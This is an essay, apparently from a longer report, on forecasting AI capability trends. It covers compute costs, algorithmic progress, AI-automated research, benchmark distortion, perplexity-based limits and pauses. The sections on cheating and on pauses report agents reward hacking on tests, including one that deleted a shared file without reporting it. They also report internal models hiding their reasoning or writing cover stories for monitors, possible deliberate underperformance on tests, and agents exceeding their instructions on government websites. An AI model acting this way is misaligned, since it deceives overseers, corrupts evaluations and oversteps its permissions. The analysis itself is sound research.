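Money is the most serious limit on growth in computing power over the next few years. Epoch AI expected spending on AI chips and data centers to approach an annual rate of $1 trillion in 2026, almost 1% of the world's output. To keep compute growing fourfold a year while chip performance per dollar improves 1.49-fold a year, spending would have to grow 2.7-fold a year. Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, it would reach about $7 trillion in 2029 and $19 trillion in 2030, roughly a sixth of what the world produces today. Epoch AI concludes that such growth is possible only if AI greatly speeds up the whole economy. In June it also projected that capital spending at Microsoft,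 Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026, after which they would have to borrow or draw on savings.

People have predicted a slowdown before. An older report from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, expected progress to depend less on increases in compute. In 2025 Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimated that each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year between planning a project and using it, so investors wait longer to learn whether the project was profitable. OpenAI's spending was then growing about 2.2-fold a year. At that rate it would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but longer lead times would delay that to about 2035. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, has since testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, triple the figure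 for 2025. The argument about lead times may still be right, but growth in OpenAI's compute budget had not slowed a year later.

**Data.** Epoch AI's 2024 report *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* estimates that the indexed web holds about 500 trillion words of unique text and should grow by about 50% by 2030. Under the standard recipe for training language models, the amount of text rises with the square root of compute, so if compute grows fivefold each year, text must grow 2.2-fold. Images, audio and video might triple the supply, but at that rate they would add only 16 months. Developers have partly avoided this limit by turning to reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and learns from whether it succeeds. This requires well-designed tasks instead of more text, but these may run short too. Cunningham and colleagues found almost no public estimates of what companies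 spend on data, so outsiders cannot tell how close this limit is.

### Comparison with the 2020 economy

If growth in training compute slowed sharply, forecasters would have to extrapolate beyond their data, as election modelers did in the 2020 recession, when the economy shrank at an annual rate of 32%. Training compute has grown at least fourfold a year for more than a decade, so there is no data from that period on how fast AI improves when compute only doubles in a year.

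But a slowdown in compute would be easier to foresee than the pandemic was. Companies sign power contracts and break ground on data centers about two years before they can use them, and chip plants take longer still. A forecaster in late 2026 can reasonably estimate the world's AI compute in 2028, whereas nobody in January 2020 could have predicted the spring growth figure that election models needed. A slowdown should also be gradual, because even flat spending adds to the stock of chips for several years. A sudden loss of chips or electricity, which Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* mentions as a possible shock, would be much more like 2020.

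Election forecasters can use growth figures published by the US government, but AI companies mostly don't disclose how they divide their compute among training, experiments and customers. Compute also depends on AI progress, because better models bring in the money that pays for chips. Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026. Disappointing models would therefore slow the growth of compute, which would hold back the next models.

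### Same history, different forecasts

To predict how AI ability would change if growth in compute halved, a forecaster needs to know how much of past progress compute caused. Forecasters can't work this out from the record because staff numbers and algorithms changed at the same time, a problem statisticians call confounding. While training compute grew fivefold a year, the staff of leading AI companies grew two- to threefold, and better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result to about a third each year.

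To measure the contribution of algorithms, researchers usually estimate how much improvement the extra compute should have produced and attribute the rest to algorithms, so any error in the compute estimate carries over to the algorithmic one. Cunningham and colleagues list estimates of algorithmic progress from 1.5× to 10× a year, which vary partly with the scale of the models and whether the estimate covers all of training or only its first stage. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates 60× by tracking the model that has reached each level of ability with the least training compute so far.

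Here is an invented example. Over the past few years, the time horizon has doubled three times a year and compute has grown fivefold a year, or 2.32 doublings. One forecaster credits compute with all of the progress:

doublings of the horizon per year = 1.29 × doublings of compute per year

Another credits compute with half, and expects the other half to continue whatever happens to compute:

doublings of the horizon per year = 1.5 + 0.65 × doublings of compute per year

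Both equations give three doublings for the past. This scenario halves the growth of compute to 1.16 doublings a year, or about 2.2×. This is not extreme, since the computing power of new chips is growing only 2.5-fold a year. The table starts from a horizon of 40 hours.

| Forecast | Doubling time | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute growth continues (either equation) | 4 months | 320 hours | 2,560 hours | 20,480 hours |
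| Growth halves, compute gets half the credit | 5.3 months | 190 hours | 905 hours | 4,300 hours |
| Growth halves, compute gets all the credit | 8 months | 113 hours | 320 hours | 905 hours |

Without a slowdown, it would take 23 months before an AI could complete tasks that take a person a working year, about 2,000 hours. With a slowdown, it would take 30 months under the half-credit equation and 45 under the other.

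We could not tell which equation is right from ordinary variation in compute growth. If compute had grown fourfold in one year and sixfold in another, the two forecasts for either year would differ by at most about 0.2 of a doubling, or 15% of the horizon. METR's estimates for single models are much less precise than that.

The half-credit equation may also overestimate the other half, because investors who cut back on chips would probably hire fewer researchers too.

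### A study of a slowdown in compute

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, attribute nearly all growth in the time horizon to compute. They assume that the horizon depends on training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, and that algorithms improve through experiments limited by compute, not by researchers' time. Under these assumptions, once compute has grown steadily for a while, growth in both algorithmic efficiency and the horizon is proportional to growth in compute, so halving compute growth would halve horizon growth.

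Adding researchers to the equation changes the result only slightly. With estimates for OpenAI, halving compute growth then cuts horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%.

A partial test used two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Within each family, the developers used the same methods at different sizes, so compute varied but algorithms did not. Horizon plotted against compute on logarithmic scales was close to a straight line, with a similar slope in both families, though it flattened somewhat for the largest models.

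The slope was about 0.45, so five times as much compute doubles the horizon. At the recent growth rate of fivefold a year, compute alone would account for about one doubling a year. The horizon doubled about 1.7 times a year on METR's original trend and 2.8 times a year on its later one. Training compute would therefore directly account for about 37% to 61% of the progress, and better algorithms would account for most of the remainder. Two model families are thin evidence, however, and the forecast depends on whether algorithms would have improved without more compute for experiments, which the comparison cannot show.

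Whitfill and colleagues then applied their equation to OpenAI's 2025 projection of its spending, in which compute grows at roughly its old pace until about 2028 and then more slowly. Under that projection, AI reaches a one-month horizon at 50% success in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% success, it reaches that horizon seven years later than it would on the simple trend. Delays are longer for harder milestones because more of the remaining progress falls in the slow period. If the flattening in the two model families is real, the delays are even longer.

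The baseline is already out of date. At METR's recent pace, AI would reach a one-month horizon in mid-2027, before the slowdown in OpenAI's projection, so the four-year delay for that milestone would largely disappear. A slowdown would still delay harder milestones.

### Where better algorithms come from

If new algorithms can come from experiments that use little compute, they could partly make up for a slowdown in compute growth. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) estimates the compute used to develop each of 36 innovations in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Half of them would have been possible even if nobody could have used more compute than it took to train GPT-2, or more than eight H100 chips at once. Barnett concludes that caps on compute alone probably wouldn't slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

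But counting innovations ignores how much compute each one saves. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) started from an earlier estimate that algorithms became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They removed innovations from a small modern model one at a time and measured how much more compute it then needed. Together, these innovations improved efficiency less than tenfold. Adding other innovations from the literature still left the total below a hundredfold.

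Gundlach and colleagues found the missing gains by comparing methods at different scales. The Transformer, the design behind today's language models, replaced an older design called the LSTM. It needed about an eighth of the LSTM's compute to reach a modest standard of performance and a 29th to reach a stricter one. Extrapolated to the largest runs of 2017, the fraction falls to a 77th. The researchers attribute 88% of the gains they could reconstruct, measured in doublings, to this change and to a better rule for balancing data against model size, both of which bring larger gains as compute grows.

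Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* explains how this could mislead a forecaster. Someone who compares each year's models with an old method sees the gap widen and infers that researchers keep finding new improvements, but a single improvement may be giving larger gains as compute grows. In that case, slower compute growth would also slow apparent algorithmic progress, and the equation that attributes all progress to compute would be closer to the truth.

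The largest Transformers in these experiments had about 29 million parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, so the figures for large models are extrapolations. The figures also stop in 2023 and cover only pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Cunningham and colleagues add that researchers may have found methods suited to large scales because companies were scaling up, and that with less compute researchers might have looked for different methods.

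### When training compute stops measuring the same thing

Each new GPT model had used roughly 100 times as much training compute as the one before, until OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025. GPT-5 probably used less than its immediate predecessor, GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), yet it was better at many useful tasks, such as coding. An equation based on training compute would have predicted a worse model.

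The explanation is post-training, the stage after pre-training, where developers use reinforcement learning. Until 2024, most models used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. Then researchers found better ways to use post-training. In Epoch AI's illustration, developers could spend $20 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training to match a model that would once have needed $200 million and $2 million. OpenAI scaled up post-training on a smaller model because it lacked the time, data and experimental compute to do so on a larger one.

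This kind of gain can't last. If pre-training uses 100 units of compute and post-training uses 1, a tenfold increase in post-training raises the total by only 9%. The next tenfold increase raises it by 82%, from 110 to 200, and the one after that multiplies it by 5.5. Epoch AI cites an estimate that post-training compute could grow tenfold every four months, so the gain would last about a year. Epoch AI therefore expected GPT-6 to use more training compute than GPT-4.5.

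The definition of training compute is also uncertain. Epoch AI asks whether a small model's training compute should include that of a larger model that generated its training data. Final training runs used only about a tenth of OpenAI's research compute in 2024. The company's spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion to $9 billion in the year its main model's training compute fell, so total spending would have misled a forecaster less than the compute of a single run.

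The relationship between time and ability also changed. The first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, came out in September 2024. Since then, the best score on Epoch AI's index has risen by 14 points a year, while models not trained to reason this way have improved by 6. An equation fitted to the earlier models would have underestimated the later ones' scores, even with the correct figure for compute.

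Reasoning models also use more inference compute, the calculation a model does while it works, so a model's ability depends on how much compute its users give it. In OpenAI's tests for *GPT-5.6* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol turned 24.9% of a set of known software flaws into working attacks when it had two hours for each, and 33.7% when it had six. Running four agents instead of one raised its score on a test of command-line work only from 88.8% to 91.9%. Extra inference compute helps far more on some tasks than on others, so no single figure for compute predicts the result.

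An extreme case came in September 2026, when OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about equations of fluid flow. Live Science reported that month that about 10,000 AI agents had found it in 88 hours, equivalent to a century of continuous work by one agent. We cannot tell from the compute used to train the model whether anyone will pay for work on that scale. It is also unclear how much of the result came from scale. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of Buckmaster's unpublished work, while OpenAI denies having seen it.

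Inference capacity is growing faster than raw computing power. Epoch AI's measure of how much work chips can do for AI agents, which accounts for memory and connections between chips, grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing power grew 2.6-fold. So a forecaster who counts only calculations per second may see a slowdown while agents keep getting cheaper to run.

### AI that does AI research

Trends can also speed up. Kwa and colleagues expected limits on compute to slow the growth of time horizons somewhat. But they also expected growth to speed up once horizons reached tens of hours, as they now have, because companies would then automate much of AI research.

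Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code per engineer per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and Claude wrote more than 80% of the company's new code. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated producing about four times as much as they would without AI. Anthropic thinks that the code count overstates the gain and that the true speedup in March was somewhat less than fourfold.

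Tests with a fixed goal show the largest gains. Anthropic gives each new model some code that trains a small AI and asks it to make the code run faster. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 made it about 3 times as fast, and by April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. At OpenAI, the share of research compute used by AI to write code internally grew 100-fold in the first half of 2026.

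Whether this feeds on itself depends on how much each improvement speeds up the next. Cunningham and colleagues express the condition for a self-sustaining acceleration, one that would continue without more people or chips, as

return to research × gain in research effort per index point × index points per unit of algorithmic progress > 1

They calculate the return to research by dividing the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by the growth rate of research inputs. Efficiency and inputs have both roughly tripled each year, so the return is about 1. From past models, they estimate that each 2.7-fold gain in efficiency adds about 6.5 points to Epoch AI's index. To meet the condition, each additional point must therefore raise research effort by at least 1/6.5, or about 15%.

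They compare that with what has happened. Claude models gained 16 points between February 2025 and Claude Opus 4.8. If the fourfold speedup is accurate and there was no speedup at the start, each point added about 9%, since 1.09^16 is about 4. At that rate, a 1% gain in efficiency leads to another gain of about 0.6%, then 0.3%, and so on, for a total of about 2.4%. Above the threshold, each gain would be larger than the last.

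The result depends heavily on the estimate of algorithmic progress, which is uncertain. The table shows the results for other published estimates, still assuming that research inputs triple each year.

| Algorithmic progress per year | Return to research | Gain in research effort needed per point |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5× | 0.83 | 18% |
| 3× | 1.00 | 15% |
| 3.5× | 1.14 | 13% |
| 10× | 2.10 | 7% |

With the highest estimate, a gain of 9% per point would already be enough. But if the true speedup were twofold instead of fourfold, each point would have added only about 4%, which is too little in every row. Research inputs have probably grown faster than threefold lately as companies spend more on AI coding, which would raise the threshold. The 9% is also an average, and Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point is increasing. The calculation supports their view that the feedback was probably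 not self-sustaining but was getting stronger. Their paper appeared in September, before METR found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before.

Experiments could still limit the pace. Suppose a research project takes ten weeks, six for writing code and analyzing results and four for running experiments on the available chips. If AI does the six weeks of work four times as fast, the project takes 5.5 weeks, a speedup of 1.8. If AI does it 100 times as fast, the project still takes just over four weeks, a speedup of about 2.5. Only more compute or better-chosen experiments can shorten the four weeks of experiments. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) nonetheless argues there is a good chance that compute would not hold back an acceleration driven by better software. Barnett's count of innovations that needed little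 compute supports that view, but the work by Gundlach and colleagues on scale weighs against it.

AI may also speed up only some parts of the work. Cunningham and colleagues point out that a program already running at half of the hardware's potential can at most double in speed, however good the AI that rewrites it. Similarly, if a task has two steps and AI reduces the compute needed for only one, progress stalls once the other step takes up nearly all the compute. They call the result a "growth spurt". While it is under way, a spurt looks the same as a lasting acceleration, which is one reason people disagree about Anthropic's scores.

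Human organization is the other possible limit. Anthropic expects human review to become the bottleneck if Claude produces code faster than people can check it, and says that people are still better at choosing which problems to work on. That advantage is shrinking. Anthropic took 129 moments when a researcher had gone off course and asked its models to propose the next step. Another Claude model, which could see how each session ended, preferred the proposal from the best model of November 2025 to the researcher's choice 51% of the time. For Mythos Preview in April, the figure was 64%. Because the researcher had chosen badly in every case, these results don't show that the models have better judgment overall.

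Forecasters who expect these limits to hold also extrapolate a different trend. Epoch AI's *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* gives much weight to shortages of experimental compute and real-world data. It extrapolates the growth of AI's economic impact instead of its test scores. That trend puts the full automation of remote work about a decade away, and the paper predicts that even this growth will slow. The two trends may differ because test scores miss some of what a job requires. In November 2026, Epoch AI tried six models on its own staff's work, and none met the standard it sets for employees. The six included GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, the two models that lead its index.

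## How company incentives and decisions could break the trends

An election forecaster's data come from people with little stake in the forecast. Government statisticians measure economic growth, and pollsters ask voters about the president. AI forecasters depend much more on the companies they forecast. These companies choose which tests to train for and which models to release, and a few of them decide whether to pay for the next, larger model. Even with plenty of chips and electricity, the trends could break because test scores stop reflecting ability or because the companies change their plans.

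### Training for the test

In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities tend to collapse when officials use them for control. He was writing about the Bank of England's attempt to steer the economy through the money supply, after which the link between money and spending weakened. The popular version, Goodhart's law, is that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. For example, when a school teaches to the exam, its pupils' marks rise faster than their knowledge.

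High test scores attract customers and investors, so AI companies have similar reasons to raise them. How much this distorts the scores matters less to a forecaster than whether the distortion is changing. A constant distortion leaves the slope of the trend line right, as with the errors in METR's human completion times. A distortion that mainly affects newer models makes the line too steep, and the forecast error grows with every year of extrapolation.

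Selective testing is the easiest distortion to measure. Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard, ranks models by showing users two anonymous answers and asking which they prefer. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh and colleagues (2025) found that the Arena let a few companies, chiefly Meta, Google and Amazon, test several versions of a model privately and publish only the best one's score. In a simulation, testing ten versions raised the best score by about 100 points, a lead that wins about 64% of comparisons. Singh and colleagues also raised their best score on the real leaderboard by entering several private versions, even when the versions were identical or nearly so.

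Selective testing has diminishing returns. If the versions' scores follow a bell curve, the best of ten is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so a gain of 100 points from testing ten versions implies a standard deviation of about 65. Testing 20 versions would then gain about 121 points, and testing 50 about 146. Selective testing would therefore cause one large jump when companies adopt it and little growth afterwards. A forecaster who fits a line across the jump will expect scores to keep rising at that rate.

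### Agents that cheat

AI agents can also raise their scores by reward hacking, which means using a shortcut that satisfies the scoring system without doing the task properly. Many companies train their models by reinforcement learning on tasks that a computer can check, so a shortcut the checker misses earns the same reward as doing the task properly.

The security startup Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026 to measure how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that each model goes through 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five runs of each variant. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in shared storage deleted a large file another team was still using and never reported it.

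Cheating rates range from 0.8% of runs for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Gemini 4 Neon and Gemini 4 Hydrogen, both from November, scored 8.0% and 18.6%. The score is an average over 25 scenarios, so a model that always cheated in one and never in the others would get 4%. Small differences near the top of the ranking therefore mean little.

To see what cheating could do to a time horizon, suppose that a model passes a share *c* of the tasks it would otherwise fail by cheating that nobody catches. The measured horizon is the task length at which honest successes and undetected cheats together make 50%. The honest success rate at that length is (0.5 − c) / (1 − c). On METR's curve with β equal to 1, which is about right for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, this gives

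measured horizon = true horizon / (1 − 2c)

The last column converts the inflation into months of progress for a horizon that doubles every four months.

| Share of failures that cheating turns into passes | Measured horizon, as a multiple of the true one | Apparent head start |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.02 | 0.1 months |
| 10% | 1.25 | 1.3 months |
| 25% | 2 | 4 months |
| 40% | 5 | 9 months |
| 50% | no limit | no limit |

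A little cheating barely matters, but the effect grows very quickly as the model cheats in closer to half of the runs it would otherwise have failed. This helps explain why METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol depended so heavily on how METR counted cheating. Gray Swan's percentages don't fit the formula directly because they count cheating in all runs.

Evaluators look for cheating but miss some of it. In its cybersecurity tests, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) uses another AI model to read each agent's reasoning and actions, and AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* calls the resulting cheating rates lower bounds. The US standards agency NIST searched for agents that solved tasks using information they should not have had, for example on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified. Staff checked every case that NIST reported, but NIST warns that its search tool may have missed others.

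If models get better at hiding their shortcuts, evaluators will miss a growing share of those shortcuts and the trend will look steeper than it is. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reports that some of the most advanced internal models hide their reasoning or write a cover story for human monitors. But OpenAI's newest models are among the least likely to cheat in Gray Swan's tests. We can't yet tell from this evidence whether the distortion is growing.

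Companies can also raise scores honestly by training models on tasks that resemble the tests. The model gets better at those tasks, but a forecaster may wrongly assume that it has improved as much at everything else. This is probably part of why human maintainers rejected about half the code changes that had passed an automated benchmark. It may also partly explain the 33-fold gap Naam found between benchmark horizons and OpenAI's internal ones, but outsiders cannot tell how much of that gap comes from training for tests and how much from unclear instructions or missing background knowledge.

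A model that recognizes a test might behave better on a safety test than it would in real use. It might also deliberately do worse on a test of ability, for instance if it predicted that a high score would lead to restrictions, and the trend would then look too flat. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, expects models to become more aware of when they are being evaluated, but the effect on ability trends is unknown.

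### The dispute over perplexity

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, so it avoids many of these problems. In November 2026, Pachocki's *Perplexity and Intelligence* proposed it as a common yardstick for AI developers and published OpenAI's figures. He argues that most of the intelligence of modern models comes from one simple process, learning to predict a very large body of data, and that other techniques mainly harness that intelligence.

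A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each possible next token a probability. Log-perplexity, also called pretraining loss, is

log-perplexity = average of −ln(p)

where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, in text it did not train on. Lower is better. A model that always gave the right token a 50% chance would score 0.69.

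In a proposal quoted in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026), Pachocki says he wants developers to agree on "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements, and not to cross each limit until they can understand and monitor AI well enough. Extrapolating from recent progress, he expects new transformative abilities at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.7, though he doesn't know which ones. OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, endorsed the idea on November 30 and called perplexity their "closest approximation of model IQ". They did not say where the first limit should be or who would enforce it, according to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026).

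Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that perplexity has held up as a measure of progress while many benchmarks have become obsolete. But if perplexity were used to set a limit, companies approaching it would want their models to look worse than they are, whereas companies on a leaderboard want theirs to look better.

A company could easily train a very capable model that scores badly on perplexity. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give the example of a very capable model that never uses the letter Z. It gives zero probability to any token containing a Z, so its perplexity on ordinary text is infinite. Auditors would notice that trick but might miss a subtler one. It may also be unclear what counts as a trick, because a company could have good technical reasons to train for something other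 than predicting the next token.

Log-perplexities are also difficult to compare between companies. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic splits text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI does. Suppose two models predict the same passage equally well, with a total −ln(p) of 1,000. If one company splits the passage into 1,250 tokens and the other into 1,600, their log-perplexities are 0.80 and 0.63. Under a cap of 0.7, one company could carry on and the other would have to stop. Scoring all models per word or per character of the same text would fix this.

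Perplexity can also stay nearly flat while ability improves greatly. Lorica reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and its later reasoning model o3 had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. If those scores are on Epoch AI's index, as they appear to be, the gap equals about 19 months of progress at the recent pace. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that the perplexity of OpenAI's models hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, and then improved greatly up to GPT-6.2. A forecaster who relied on perplexity would have seen almost no progress from 2023 to late 2025. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects the curve's shape is partly a measurement artifact. Mowshowitz doubts this but says OpenAI used only a small amount of test text.

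Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which included Anthropic's own loss curve. He called loss "an excellent research tool" that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but he objected to basing a limit on it because it leaves out much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. A cap would also push companies toward more reinforcement learning, which has safety problems of its own.

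Kaplan and Pachocki disagree less than this suggests. Pachocki already wanted other measurements alongside perplexity, and Larsen and colleagues report that he himself named the neglect of later training as a weakness. Kaplan wants to collaborate on shared measures. They disagree about how much a cap on perplexity would achieve if everything else could still improve.

Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* compares reasoning models whose developers publish the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Among models with the same underlying perplexity, scores on Epoch AI's index rose 52% as fast as the best open-weight scores did overall (95% interval 35% to 75%). If the same held for the leading companies, a cap would at most roughly halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure that it would hold, especially once later training became the only way left to improve.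 Companies would then put more money and people into later training, and the 52% comes from a period when they didn't need to.

### The Lucas critique

Ivanov's doubt is an example of a general problem that the economist Robert Lucas described in 1976. In earlier decades, high inflation had tended to go with low unemployment, and many economists thought governments could create more jobs by accepting more inflation. When governments tried this, workers and firms began to expect the inflation and built it into wages and prices. In the 1970s, inflation and unemployment rose together.

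The Lucas critique is that a statistical relationship reflects how people behave under the policies of the time. If those policies change, people adapt and the relationship may no longer hold, even if it fitted the old data well. More data from the same period won't reveal this problem. An election model would face it if, say, Congress changed how presidents are elected, because campaigns would then spend their money in different states.

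The link between compute and ability depends on people's choices in the same way. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) argues that regulators could roughly predict a new model's abilities from the resources used to build it, as long as companies improved their models mainly by scaling up pretraining. That predictability depended partly on the companies' strategy, which then changed. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on its index began to rise 90% faster in April 2024, around the time leading companies turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning. Growth in METR's time horizons sped up by 40% in October of that year.

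No chip shortage or law caused the change. The companies had found a better use for their money, and the trend broke upward.

A limit on AI development would be an even harder test of the old relationships. Anthropic now publishes figures on how much of its AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee its agents, and how it divides its compute. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* says the company would expect these numbers to shift if developers coordinated on slowing down. So an analyst could not calculate the effect of a slowdown from today's figures alone.

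### Party leaders and AI companies

The pattern in *The Party Decides* held only while party leaders kept uniting behind one candidate. AI's growth also depends on the choices of a small group, much smaller than the group of party leaders. A few companies pay for the largest training runs, and a handful of executives and investors approve them. A forecast that training compute will keep growing fivefold a year is partly a forecast of what those people will decide, and they could surprise forecasters as the Republican leaders did.

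The old pattern in presidential nominations required party leaders to agree, so it broke when they failed to. In 2016 every Republican candidate who wanted to stop Trump would have gained if someone else had dropped out. AI companies face a similar problem, since each gains if its rivals slow down first. But AI progress continues unless the companies agree to stop, and each has a reason to continue whatever the others do. The difficulty of coordination that ruined the nomination forecasts is therefore a reason to expect AI trends to last.

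### Models the public never sees

Companies can also interrupt the public record of progress without slowing down, by keeping their best models to themselves. Mills reported in November 2026, citing more than two dozen sources, that OpenAI and Anthropic both had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. Many employees no longer believed the unreleased models could be released safely. Staff were debating whether to reserve future models for internal use, and some thought the companies should stop training new ones.

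Some results from these models are already public. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, and an unreleased OpenAI model helped solve hundreds of mathematics problems.

If companies always released their models six months after finishing them, a forecaster using public releases would get the slope right but underestimate the level. With a four-month doubling time, the best public model would have about a third of the time horizon of the best internal one. A changing delay would distort the slope too. If the delay grew from nothing to six months over a year, the public would see only six months' worth of progress in that year, and the horizon would seem to double every eight months although it still doubled every four. When the companies released the models they had held back, progress would seem to speed up suddenly.

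An outsider who sees a slowdown in 2027 may have trouble telling whether AI progress has slowed or companies are just publishing less. METR's study of Anthropic shows how independent evaluators inside a company can find out, but Anthropic redacted much of what the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic says it plans to bring in evaluators from several organizations and give them access similar to that of its own risk teams.

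Some decisions delay the models themselves. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe" and that the company had delayed pretraining a recent model to improve security. An OpenAI spokesperson said that new safety requirements could slow the company's releases.

### Pauses and limits

OpenAI has stopped training its most capable models twice. It first did so in July 2026, after the disclosure of a cyberattack on the AI startup Hugging Face that involved OpenAI's models. It did so again in September, hours after disclosing that its agents had gone beyond their instructions while searching US government websites. Condon (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that the company expected to have to pause again as AI develops. Altman and Brockman later wrote that the September pause came "at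 a real competitive cost".

Neither pause is visible in the trend. A one-month pause would put the time horizon about 16% below trend, assuming a four-month doubling time and no catching up afterward, and the measurement error for individual models is much larger than that.

A longer halt would be noticeable, but its lasting effect depends on whether research stops too. Larsen and colleagues warn of an overhang, a stock of improvements that a company has discovered but not yet used. If researchers keep finding better algorithms while a limit stops large training runs, the company can use all of those algorithms as soon as the limit ends. It may then return close to the old trend.

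The table shows some cases for an AI whose 40-hour horizon would otherwise double every four months. It assumes that a perplexity cap would halve the horizon's growth, as Ivanov's estimate for the index would suggest.

| Scenario | After 6 months | After 12 months | After 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limits | 113 hours | 320 hours | 2,560 hours |
| Training stops for 6 months, research continues, full catch-up | 40 hours | 320 hours | 2,560 hours |
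| Training and research both stop for 6 months | 40 hours | 113 hours | 905 hours |
| A perplexity cap halves the pace throughout | 67 hours | 113 hours | 320 hours |

After six months, the two halts look the same, so a forecaster who sees progress stop during a limit can't tell from the scores which row comes next. Larsen and colleagues still support a perplexity limit, because even a temporary delay gives people time to prepare, but they would prefer one that also restricts research on better pretraining algorithms. They also think existing models may already be good enough for later training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher.

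Laws could have a larger effect because they would apply to every company in the country. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) compares three proposals in the US Congress, none of which had become law. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would also let the government require limits on how fast AI abilities grow.

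Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start. If horizons double every four months, a 40-hour horizon would double four and a half times in that period, to about 900 hours. Companies would know the start date in advance, and some might hurry to train large models before it, so such a law could at first speed up the trend.

A separate bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would ban superintelligent AI and pause advanced development. The government does not seem inclined to go that far. In September, President Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, agreed to share information on AI dangers, but Trump told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" because it was ahead of China.

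### Forecasts that change what they predict

Some commentators suspected that confident predictions of Trump's defeat in the primaries had helped him by making party leaders complacent. The general election offers better evidence that forecasts can affect behavior.

*Projecting Confidence* (2020), by the political scientists Sean Westwood, Solomon Messing and Yphtach Lelkes, reports experiments on how people react to election probabilities. In one experiment, participants who saw a candidate's chance of winning an imaginary race felt surer of the result than those who saw only the expected vote share. Many people misread the probabilities, which is easy to do because a candidate with a 90% chance of winning may be expected to get less than 55% of the vote.

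In another experiment, participants played a game in which voting cost money and they got some back if their side won. They voted less often when they were shown more lopsided chances of winning, but forecasts of the vote share had no clear effect. Westwood and his co-authors also found in national survey data that people who expected one candidate to win easily were less likely to report voting.

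A game with small stakes is very different from a presidential election, and people who expect a landslide may differ from other voters in many ways. But a small effect would have been enough to decide the 2016 election, though nobody can show that this happened. If about 1.6% of one side's voters stay home in a tied race, the other side wins by 0.8 points, and Trump won each of the three decisive states by less than a point.

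A forecast can have more effect when it reaches one powerful person. James Comey, then director of the FBI, told Congress eleven days before the 2016 election that the bureau had found new emails relevant to its investigation of Clinton. In his memoir he wrote that the widespread assumption that she would win may have influenced him.

AI forecasts reach a similarly small audience of people who can act on them, and some evidence suggests that these people do. Pachocki bases his proposal for limits on extrapolating OpenAI's own curve to the point where he expects new transformative abilities. Larsen and colleagues cite their own forecasts as one reason to slow AI down. In the other direction, OpenAI set itself a public target for its automated research intern and met it. Chip companies did something similar for decades when they planned their products and equipment around Moore's law, the prediction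 that the number of transistors on a chip would double about every two years. Their planning helped to keep the prediction true.

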